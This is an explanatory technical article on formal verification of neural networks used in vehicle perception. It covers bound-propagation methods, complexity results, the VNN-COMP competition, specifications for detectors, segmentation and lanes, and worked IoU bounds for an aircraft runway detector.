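# Formal verification of automotive perception networks: what has been proved, at what cost, and how far it is from the networks in vehicles

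## Perception networks and how a verifier reasons about them

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures a cloud of points) into a description of the scene around a vehicle. An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, kerb, car or sky. Lane networks output the lane lines as curves or rows of points, and some simpler ones output only the road's direction. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) network merges data from several cameras or other sensors into one top-down map, which gives the planning software positions in metres instead of pixels.

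Developers usually test such a network by running it on recorded scenes with known answers and counting the errors. The goal of formal verification is instead to prove that the output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set. This requires a specification, which defines precisely which inputs are in the set and what must be true of the output for all of them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network meets the specification or to find an input that violates it.

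### Testing and proof

Tests can cover very few of the possible small changes to even a single image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

An adversarial attack is a stronger test because it follows the network's gradients towards an error, but it can still miss one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network classified correctly after an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search within the same limits found a version that the network classified as a two. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares an attack with the paper's own exact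 method on a digit classifier, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack found errors for 39.22% of the test images. The exact method found errors for 48.98% and proved that the remaining images had none.

A proof covers only the set of inputs that its specification defines. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites the ISO/IEC 25059 standard, which defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", a requirement that no specification can express. In the survey, verification deals with small deliberate changes to an image, while robustness to blur, rain, snow and brightness changes is mostly tested on benchmark datasets.

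### Local robustness and kinds of guarantee

The property that verifiers most often check is local robustness. Take a network f, an input x, a norm p and a perturbation radius ε. The allowed inputs form a ball around x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The network is locally robust at x if f(x′) lies in a set A of acceptable outputs for every x′ in the ball. For a classifier, A contains all outputs in which the correct class c has the highest score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, writes this as an optimisation problem in which the minimum of f_c(x′) − f_k(x′) over the ball must be positive for every other class k. A detector or a lane network needs a different A, and choosing it is a separate problem.

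The changes that a radius ε allows depend on the norm. Under the L-infinity norm, every input value may change by up to ε, independently of the others. The L2 norm limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to ε, so a large change to a few pixels can leave no room for changes to the rest. A radius should also be reported with its pixel scale, since 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 is one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255.

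A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" about a network that is robust. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open, although Tjeng and colleagues point out that a longer limit lets it settle more of them.

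The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the programs compute with rounded numbers. Li and colleagues cite two studies which found that rounding makes some complete verifiers unsound, and that an adversary can exploit this to fool them. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes its program as sound up to floating-point rounding and notes that the leading tools compute the same way.

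A guarantee can also be either deterministic, meaning it holds with certainty, or probabilistic, meaning it holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, over the random samples the method draws. Randomized smoothing, which takes the majority or median of a network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input, gives probabilistic guarantees. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents another sampling method, available in the verification tool NNV, for networks that exact analysis cannot handle.

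### Interval bounds

Many of the networks that verifiers handle alternate two steps. An affine step multiplies the values v of one layer by weights and adds constants, z = Wv + b. A ReLU step then replaces every negative value with zero, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Because a ball contains too many inputs to run through these steps one by one, a verifier computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before, a method called bound propagation.

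Interval bound propagation (IBP), the version that needs the least computation, keeps one lower and one upper limit per value. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. An affine step turns the midpoint into Wμ + b and the half-width into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

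IBP loses precision because it discards how values depend on each other. Suppose a network copies an input x in [−1, 1] into h₁ = x and h₂ = x, then outputs y = h₁ − h₂. The output is always 0. But IBP retains only that h₁ and h₂ each lie in [−1, 1], so it includes the case h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, which no input produces, and returns [−2, 2]. This error accumulates over many layers, and on networks with ordinary training the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

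### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then replaces each layer with its expression in terms of the previous one until only the inputs remain. In the example, y = h₁ − h₂ = x − x = 0, so the lower and upper bounds are both exactly 0.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built the method known as CROWN on this idea. For each neuron it needs two straight lines, one below and one above the activation function over the range that the neuron's input can take. The method then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient contributes its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient its lower line. The result is a linear function of the input, Λx′ + c, and its maximum over the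 ball has a closed form:

Λx + ε‖Λ‖_q + c, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For the L-infinity norm, ‖Λ‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

ReLU causes a loss of precision only where its input can take both signs. If l ≥ 0 the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0. Both are linear. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable: its graph has a kink, and the smallest convex region around the graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). With z for the neuron's input and r for its output, three inequalities describe the triangle:

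r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so tighter limits on z shrink the error quickly. CROWN can use only one linear lower bound, r ≥ αz, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

If the second copy passes through a ReLU, the output becomes y = h₁ − ReLU(h₂), with x still in [−1, 1]. The output equals x for negative x and 0 for positive x, so the true range is [−1, 0]. The upper edge of the triangle is the line (x + 1)/2, which gives y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2. This is never below −1, so the lower bound is exact. The upper bound depends on the slope α of the triangle's lower line. With α = 0 the method gets y ≤ x, which gives a bound of 1, while α = 1 gives y ≤ x − x = 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN optimizes the slopes by gradient descent.

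### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers push a geometric shape, such as a zonotope, forwards through the network. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own coefficient in [−1, 1]. Two values can share a coefficient, which preserves their dependence. In the first example, (h₁, h₂) equals t·(1, 1) with t in [−1, 1]. This is a line segment instead of a square, so the difference h₁ − h₂ is again exactly 0.

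An affine step maps a zonotope to another zonotope without error, but an unstable ReLU does not, so the verifier encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope with a new generator for the error. For ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], it can use the band x/2 + 1/4 + t₂/4, which contains the whole graph. This gives bounds of [−1, 0.5] on y = x − ReLU(x).

A star set adds constraints to the same scheme. Tumlin and colleagues define it as all points c + Σ aᵢvᵢ whose coefficients a satisfy a list of linear inequalities Pa ≤ q. Those inequalities can express the full triangle, so the star set gives [−1, 0] here, but the verifier must solve a linear program to find each bound. The verifier can also split the star at the kink and continue with one star for each side. This keeps the analysis exact, but the number of stars can double with every unstable neuron.

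| Method | Bounds on y = x − ReLU(x), x in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2, 1] |
| Linear bounds, slope α = 0 | [−1, 1] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 0.5] |
| Linear bounds, slope α = 1 | [−1, 0] |
| Star set with the triangle | [−1, 0] |
| True range | [−1, 0] |

### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 0, but the verifier used slope 0 and got an upper bound of 1. It can split the neuron into two cases. If x ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = x ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs x and y = 0. The two cases cover every input, and y ≤ 0 in both, so the verifier has proved the property.

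In a network this small, a better slope would have been enough without a split, but this is no longer true with a second neuron. Let y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x). The output never exceeds 0.5, but the two triangles together allow 0.75 at x = 0, whatever slopes the verifier chooses. Splitting on the sign of x closes the gap. For x ≥ 0, splitting the second neuron also stabilises the first, so both are active and y is exactly 0.5. For x ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and the input of the first lies in the smaller range [−0.5, 0.5], where its new triangle gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 ≤ 0.5.

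Branch and bound repeats this systematically. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest margin between the correct class and a rival. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds in that branch. If the upper bound is zero or negative, the property fails. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates one branch where it is active and one where it is inactive, and computes new bounds for each. A branch with no unstable neurons left is a linear program that can be solved exactly, so the search always ends and the method is complete. α,β-CROWN works this way and uses linear bounds for the bounding step.

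Tjeng and colleagues reach completeness by another route. They give each unstable neuron a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 and write four constraints:

r ≤ z − l(1 − a), r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≥ 0

These constraints force r = z when a = 1 and r = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs then does the branching. If a may take fractional values, the constraints reduce to the triangle, so the exact and approximate methods differ only in whether a must be 0 or 1.

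On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the largest L-infinity radius incomplete methods could certify was less than half the true radius.

### What the cost depends on

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Unstable neurons matter more, because each one may force a split. Tjeng and colleagues timed their exact verifier on several classifiers of handwritten digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale:

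| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, mean | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but one takes almost forty times as long to verify as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs is the slowest. Unstable neurons do not fully explain this, since it has slightly fewer of them than the largest network. The verifier also could not rule out any of the nine rival digits in advance for this network, whereas it ruled out almost seven on average for the largest. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives an illustrative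 example in which a model with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

Input dimension, the number of values that the specification lets vary, separately increases verification time. ReLUs divide the input space into regions on which the network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, there can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case than checking every region. Even for a network of fixed depth, the exponent in the worst-case running time must then grow in proportion to d.

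When a network has few inputs, the verifier can divide the ranges of the inputs instead of those of the neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list benchmark networks that suit this method, with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. They also list an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, for which dividing the ranges is infeasible if all the inputs vary. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 6.2 million input values.

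Memory is the remaining constraint. To tighten the bounds inside a network, CROWN runs a separate backward pass for each intermediate layer, with one row of coefficients for each neuron it bounds. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights, but on a 32-by-32 map it produces 65,536 values. Expressing all of them through an earlier layer of the same size takes about 4.3 billion coefficients, or 17 GB in single precision, for the lower bounds alone. On a 512-by-512 map, the same weights produce 16.8 million values. Programs avoid part of this by exploiting the zeros that convolutions leave in the matrix, or by computing linear bounds only for the unstable neurons, as LeCates and Wu do. Driving needs high image resolution, which still increases memory use without adding parameters.

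### The hardness of exact verification

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the original proof that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. An exact verifier must solve this problem, and a counterexample is an input that satisfies one list of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each, into a network. Each clause becomes a unit that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which outputs 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

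Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found several gaps in the proof. For example, it had not shown that when counterexamples exist, at least one has a reasonably short description. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also proved that it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit, because an algorithm can try every pattern of active and inactive nodes and solve a linear program for each.

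Approximating the certified radius is also hard. According to Li and colleagues, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify.

This is the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision avoidance networks that had 300 ReLUs each, for which a naive search would have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

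### How the verification competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues set out, networks come in the ONNX format and specifications in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if no input fits the description. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a timeout for each instance. The timeouts may add up to six hours per benchmark, although two of the 2026 benchmarks exceed that. The organisers run all tools on Amazon cloud machines, and each team chooses among three equally priced types: one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and two with fewer processors and a GPU of 16 or 24 GB. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. Tools get no bonus for finishing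 before the timeout. The points are then scaled so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 and the others a proportional share. The right answers are generally not known beforehand, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that the organisers can check by running the network. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds the counterexample.

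## Stating what a box, a pixel map or a lane estimate must satisfy

Unlike a classifier, a detector has no single class that must keep the highest score. The VNN-COMP benchmarks include a small version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors that predict all their boxes in one pass. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, this network divides an image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, which gives 845 candidate boxes encoded in 21,125 numbers. Most candidates lie on background and have low scores, so their classes can change without affecting the final result. A rule that no candidate may change class would therefore reject the network for harmless changes.

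Whether a relevant candidate box is kept also depends on its neighbours, because several candidates usually cover the same object and non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps only the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group. Developers then match the remaining boxes with labelled objects by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of formal guarantees for detectors to IoU matching, NMS and the prediction of box coordinates, and consider certified defences in this field to be at an early stage.

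### Four specifications for detectors

The weakest specification in use requires at least one candidate i to keep the right class c and a score s of at least κ:

for every x′ in B(x, ε) there is an i with classᵢ(x′) = c and sᵢ(x′) ≥ κ

The YOLO benchmark uses a condition of this kind, and its formula does not include position, so the verdict can be wrong. If one pedestrian steps off the kerb while another waits at a bus stop, a perturbation may erase every box on the first, and the property still holds because a candidate box remains on the second.

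A verifier that bounds each candidate separately proves a stronger property, that the same candidate succeeds on every perturbed image. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the border between two cells, and the candidates in the two cells have scores that vary between 0.4 and 0.7 but always add up to 1.1. One of them is always at least 0.55, so the specification holds for κ = 0.5. But neither candidate always stays above 0.5, so separate bounds cannot prove the specification. *ROSAR* (2024), which studies a YOLOX detector for sonar images, also defines robustness through the scores of individual boxes, and considers a full proof infeasible in most cases for networks of that size.

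Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use position instead. Their specification compares the highest-scoring box b₁ with the labelled box g:

min IoU(b₁(x′), g) ≥ t, over all x′ in the ball

IoU is not a linear function of the box coordinates, so it needs its own bounding method. The IoU property was written for an aircraft camera with one runway in view, and it assumes that the same candidate box keeps the highest score. In a street, the top box may switch from a pedestrian to a parked car, and the property then fails although the detector still finds both. The property can also hold when it should not. If a lorry is 400 pixels wide and the box covers only its left 240 pixels at full height, the IoU is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5 even if the missing 160 pixels are the part that blocks the lane.

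The other two specifications apply to the final list of boxes D(x′). No object disappears if, for every x′ and every labelled object g,

max IoU(b, g) · [class(b) = class(g)] ≥ τ, over all b in D(x′)

where the bracket is 1 if the classes agree and 0 otherwise. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, use this formula for one object at a time. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, have one version with the class condition and one without it. Without it, a detector that reports a pedestrian as a traffic sign passes. Both of their versions also require at least as many boxes as labelled objects.

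The detector reports no false object if every box in D(x′) overlaps a labelled object of the same class by at least τ. Elboher and colleagues also require that D(x′) contain no more boxes than there are labels. This specification is of little use without the previous one, because an empty list satisfies it. It also wrongly counts a box as false when the detector finds a real pedestrian whom the annotator overlooked.

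### How thresholding and NMS change the verdict

Liu and colleagues describe NMS by three rules. Every box in the final list has a score of at least ι. NMS deletes a candidate above that score only if the list contains a box of the same class that scores at least as high and overlaps it by at least η. Any two boxes of the same class in the list overlap by less than η.

These rules make the final list a discontinuous function of the input. If ι is 0.5 and a score falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the box disappears. Changes in the ranking can have larger effects. Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side, boxes A and C fit them exactly, and box B lies between A and C. All three boxes have the same height, and η is 0.5.

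| Candidate | Horizontal extent in pixels | Original score | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 6 to 26 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| C | 12 to 32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

B has an IoU of 14/26, or about 0.54, with each of A and C, while A and C have an IoU of 0.25 with each other. On the original image, NMS keeps A and C and deletes B. After one score changes by 0.02, it keeps B and deletes A and C, which leaves one box for two people.

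With τ = 0.6, both pedestrians have now disappeared from the final list. A proof about the raw outputs would not detect this, even if it checked class, score and position, because A and C are still high-scoring candidates with a perfect fit. With τ = 0.5, the disappearance formula does not report an error either, since B overlaps each pedestrian by 0.54. The box count of Elboher and colleagues detects the error unless the detector also places a false box on a litter bin, which brings the total back to two. A specification that assigned a different box to each pedestrian would detect the error even then.

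Liu and colleagues say that the methods of Cohen and colleagues and of Elboher and colleagues both leave out NMS. Their own check starts from a region that contains the raw outputs and looks for a "safe" candidate, which must meet two conditions throughout the region:

- It has the right class, a score of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with the label.
- Any box that could delete it also has an IoU of at least τ with the label.

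One safe candidate is enough. If NMS keeps it, the object has a good box. If NMS deletes it, the second rule guarantees that the list contains a box that could delete it, and that box is also good enough. In the example, A is safe for τ = 0.5 but not for τ = 0.6. The argument about NMS is a proof, but Liu and colleagues estimate the region from random samples, so the complete guarantee is probabilistic.

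### Segmentation

In segmentation, a pixel p is robust if its predicted class ŷₚ(x′) equals its label yₚ for every x′ in the ball. A specification that requires every pixel to be robust fails if even one pixel on the edge between road and kerb can change class, although that hardly matters for driving.

A more tolerant specification sets a minimum for the share of robust pixels:

R = (number of robust pixels) / (number of all pixels)

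This can hide the loss of a small object. Images in the Cityscapes street-scene dataset have 2048 by 1024 pixels. A distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels takes up 0.05% of such an image, so the network can lose the whole person while R stays at 99.9%.

R can also be too pessimistic, because it considers each pixel separately. If one perturbation changes the left half of a traffic sign and another changes the right half, but none changes both, R treats the whole sign as lost. No single perturbed image loses more than half of it. Worst-case IoU avoids this by looking at one perturbed image at a time. For a class c it is

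min |Ŷ_c(x′) ∩ Y_c| / |Ŷ_c(x′) ∪ Y_c|, over all x′ in the ball

where Y_c is the set of pixels with label c and Ŷ_c(x′) the set that the network assigns to c. Per-pixel results give a lower bound. If T pixels have the label c, r of them are robust, and m pixels with other labels could turn into c, the worst-case IoU is at least r/(T + m). With T = 1,000, r = 900 and m = 200, that is 0.75. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, build networks with a fixed limit on how fast the output can change, and use it to compute worst-case performance under L2 perturbations for a wide range of such measures.

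An IoU computed per class still combines all objects of that class. If one pedestrian near the car covers 60,000 pixels and a child further away covers 1,000, the network can miss the child entirely and still have an IoU of 0.98 for pedestrians.

### Lanes

Lane estimates are easier to specify because they are numbers with a physical meaning. A network may output the lateral offset d of the lane line from the vehicle, the heading angle ψ between the two, and the curvature k. The specification then sets a tolerance for each, relative to reference values marked with a star:

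|d(x′) − d\*| ≤ δ_d, |ψ(x′) − ψ\*| ≤ δ_ψ, |k(x′) − k\*| ≤ δ_k

These inequalities are linear, so ordinary verifiers can handle them directly, but three small errors can add up. At a distance s ahead, the line lies approximately d + ψs + ks²/2 to the side. With tolerances of 0.2 m for d, 0.01 radians for ψ and 0.0004 per metre for k, the estimate can be off by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2 m at 50 m ahead. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.8 m on each side, so an estimate that satisfies all three bounds could still lead the car out of its lane.

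Other lane networks output points along the line, and the specification limits how far each point may move sideways, |uⱼ(x′) − uⱼ\*| ≤ δ for every j. If δ is in pixels, the same tolerance covers more metres at greater distances. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 10 pixels correspond to 10 cm at a distance of 10 m and to 80 cm at 80 m. A tolerance in metres at fixed distances would solve both problems. It is also linear in the offset, heading and curvature, since s is constant at each distance.

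### What the output is compared with

All of these formulas need a reference. One of the two common choices, used in Liu and colleagues' general definition of robustness, is the network's own output on the original image. If a detector misses a pedestrian in that image and in every perturbed version of it, its output never changes, so the verifier certifies it as robust.

For the disappearance property, Liu and colleagues use a labelled box, as do Cohen and colleagues and Elboher and colleagues, so a detector that always misses the pedestrian fails. However, only annotated images have labels, and some labels are wrong. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets. A label is also valid only if the perturbation leaves the scene unchanged. Cohen and colleagues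 explicitly assume that the perturbation does not move the true box, but a large enough perturbation ball contains images in which nobody could see the object.

Neither reference defines "pedestrian". A definition would have to determine whether any given array of pixel values shows a pedestrian, and no such formula exists. A local proof therefore doesn't establish that the network recognises pedestrians in general. The scope of the task must also be decided. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether a carmaker should require its supplier's classifier to recognise every object within lidar range, or every object above a certain size in pixels.

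An image generator can supply the reference instead. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay within a slightly wider interval around the given value. This check is useful only if the generated image really shows the vehicle at that distance.

### Requirements over time

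Some errors are visible only across several frames. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its sensors had detected her. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the vehicle could not predict her path.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a language for such requirements. Its formulas range over the objects in each frame of a recording and can measure the time between frames. One example is that an object must keep its class for as long as it is visible. If O(i) is the set of objects in frame i, this means

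class(i, o) = class(i + 1, o) for every frame i and every object o in both O(i) and O(i + 1)

In six frames from the KITTI driving dataset, the detector SqueezeDet violated this requirement by relabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame. The formula can give the wrong verdict, since a detector that calls the cyclist a pedestrian in every frame satisfies it, while one that corrects an early mistake does not. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a weaker version that requires the right class in, for example, four out of five frames.

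Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) can describe how regions overlap, which TQTL cannot. For example, it can express that a car's boxes in successive frames must overlap by at least 10% of their area, or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. These checks need no labels, so they avoid part of the reference problem.

So far, these logics have been used for monitoring, not for proofs about networks. Hekmatnejad and colleagues evaluate STPL formulas on finished recordings, and restrict some operators so that this takes polynomial time. *PerceMon* (2021) monitors a similar extension of TQTL while the system is running. A monitor can detect rule violations in the frames it receives, but gives no guarantee for other frames. A proof would need a specification of all allowed video sequences. At KITTI's frame interval of 0.04 seconds, a requirement over one second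 involves about 25 runs of the network. The proof would also have to cover the tracker that matches boxes of the same object across frames.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the specification format of VNN-COMP, allowed only one network with one input and one output. It had no formal grammar, and solvers accepted incompatible variants. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the syntax, the types and the exact mathematical meaning of a query, and extend what it can describe:

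- A network can have several inputs and outputs, such as a camera image and a lidar scan, or boxes and class scores.
- A query can refer to values inside the network.
- A query can contain several networks, or several copies of the same one.

With two copies of the network, the reference no longer has to come from a recorded image. The query can let both inputs vary within ε of each other and compare the outputs. It can also compare a trained network with the compressed version for the vehicle's processor. Users of version 1.0 had to merge such networks into one file first, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. An aircraft-taxiing benchmark had a property that limited the output by a linear function of the input. Because of the format's restrictions, its network needed an added connection that copies the inputs to the output.

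Types also make the treatment of rounding explicit. A query can specify 32-bit floating-point numbers or use the type "real", which lets the solver ignore rounding errors.

The formulas still contain only comparisons, addition, subtraction, multiplication, "and" and "or". They have no quantifiers, so "at least one candidate" has to be written as a list of all candidates. For the small YOLO network, a counterexample to the weakest specification has to satisfy 845 conditions, each stating that one candidate has the wrong class or too low a score. A query can in principle express IoU by replacing the division with the condition that the intersection is at least τ times the union, and handling the minima and maxima as separate cases. This leaves products of coordinates, which solvers are not required to support. Writing out the NMS rules in the same way would involve up to 356,590 pairs of boxes.

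In VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 regular-track benchmarks came in both versions of the format, and four extended-track benchmarks came only in version 2.0. The two YOLO benchmarks were available in both versions, so the detector properties tested in the competition do not yet depend on the features new in version 2.0.

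## Bounding box overlap: the runway detector and two-stage detectors

The IoU property of Cohen and colleagues comes from aviation. A camera on a landing aircraft films the runway, an object detector draws a box around it, and a second network finds the runway's four corners inside the box. Software can then compute the aircraft's position from the corners. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, use formal verification to check whether the detector's box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box under small changes to the image. Bounding the IoU is the same problem when a car's network detects a pedestrian.

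The method first uses an existing verifier to compute, for each of the four box coordinates, an interval that holds for every allowed image. A second program then computes a lower bound on the IoU over all boxes within these intervals. If this bound reaches the threshold, the property holds.

### Two ways to bound the overlap

Let the true box be [0, 0, 10, 10], written as left, bottom, right and top edge. Suppose that the network predicts exactly this box on the original image, and that the verifier finds that each edge may move by up to 1. The left and bottom edges then lie in [−1, 1], and the right and top edges in [9, 11]. With G for the area of the true box, A for the area of the predicted box and I for the area of their overlap,

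IoU = I / (G + A − I)

The simpler method applies interval arithmetic to one operation after another:

- The predicted box is 8 to 12 wide and 8 to 12 high, so A lies in [64, 144].
- The overlap is 8 to 10 wide and 8 to 10 high, so I lies in [64, 100].
- The union G + A − I therefore lies in [100 + 64 − 100, 100 + 144 − 64] = [64, 180].

In general, this gives

I_min / (G + A_max − I_min) ≤ IoU ≤ I_max / (G + A_min − I_max)

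The lower bound is 64/180, or about 0.36, which is too low to prove that a threshold of 0.5 is met. The upper bound, 100/64, is uninformative because it is above 1. Like interval bounds inside a network, the method ignores the dependence between values. It combines the area of the largest possible box with the overlap of the smallest, although no single box has both.

The formula printed in the paper adds the overlap in the denominator instead of subtracting it. In this example, it would give an upper bound of 0.44, although the IoU is 1 when the two boxes coincide, and it would reduce the lower bound to 0.19. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contains the same error, the paper's experiments make the simpler method look worse than it is.

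The second method is exact for the given intervals. It relies on the fact that, for overlapping boxes, the IoU falls whenever one edge of the predicted box moves away from its true position. If the edge moves outwards, the overlap stays the same and the union grows. If it moves inwards by a small distance d, both shrink. Let the overlap be w wide and h high, and let the predicted box have height H. When a vertical edge moves inwards, the overlap loses h·d of its area w·h, while the union U loses (H − h)·d. The IoU falls if the overlap loses the larger share, which means

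1/w > (H − h)/U, or U > w(H − h)

This is always true because the union contains both the overlap and a part of the predicted box, with area w(H − h), that lies outside the true box.

Each edge therefore does the most damage at one end of its interval, and the lowest IoU must occur at one of 2⁴ = 16 boxes. Four of them show the pattern:

| Predicted box | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
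| All edges inwards, [1, 1, 9, 9] | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| Shifted right and up, [1, 1, 11, 11] | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| Narrower and taller, [1, −1, 9, 11] | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |
| All edges outwards, [−1, −1, 11, 11] | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

The minimum over all 16 is 0.64, so this method proves from the same intervals that the 0.5 threshold is met. The exact upper bound is found by placing each edge at its true position, or at the nearest end of its interval if the interval does not contain that position. If the intervals are so wide that the right edge could lie left of the left edge, the lower bound is 0.

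The result is exact only for the intervals, which may contain boxes that the network never predicts. Suppose a perturbation can shift the whole box sideways by up to 3 without changing its width. The true minimum IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. But separate intervals for the left and right edges also allow a box only 4 wide, with an IoU of 0.40, so the proof fails.

### The runway detector

The runway network is small, with three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 128 channels followed by three fully connected layers. It outputs only the four coordinates of one box, with no candidate boxes, confidence scores or classes, so it does not need NMS. Its layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, almost all of them in the first fully connected layer.

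Cohen and colleagues tested it on 40 synthetic colour images of 256 by 256 pixels from LARD, a dataset of runway images. The images show the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. For the first step they compared IBP, CROWN, and CROWN-IBP, a mixture of the two that uses interval bounds inside the network and takes less computation than CROWN. The table gives the share of boxes certified for an IoU of 0.5 under L-infinity noise. The noise radii are presumably on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which would make all three smaller than one grey level.

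| Coordinate bounds | IoU bounds | Radius 0.0004 | Radius 0.0006 | Radius 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | Simple | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | Exact | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | Simple | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| CROWN | Exact | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |

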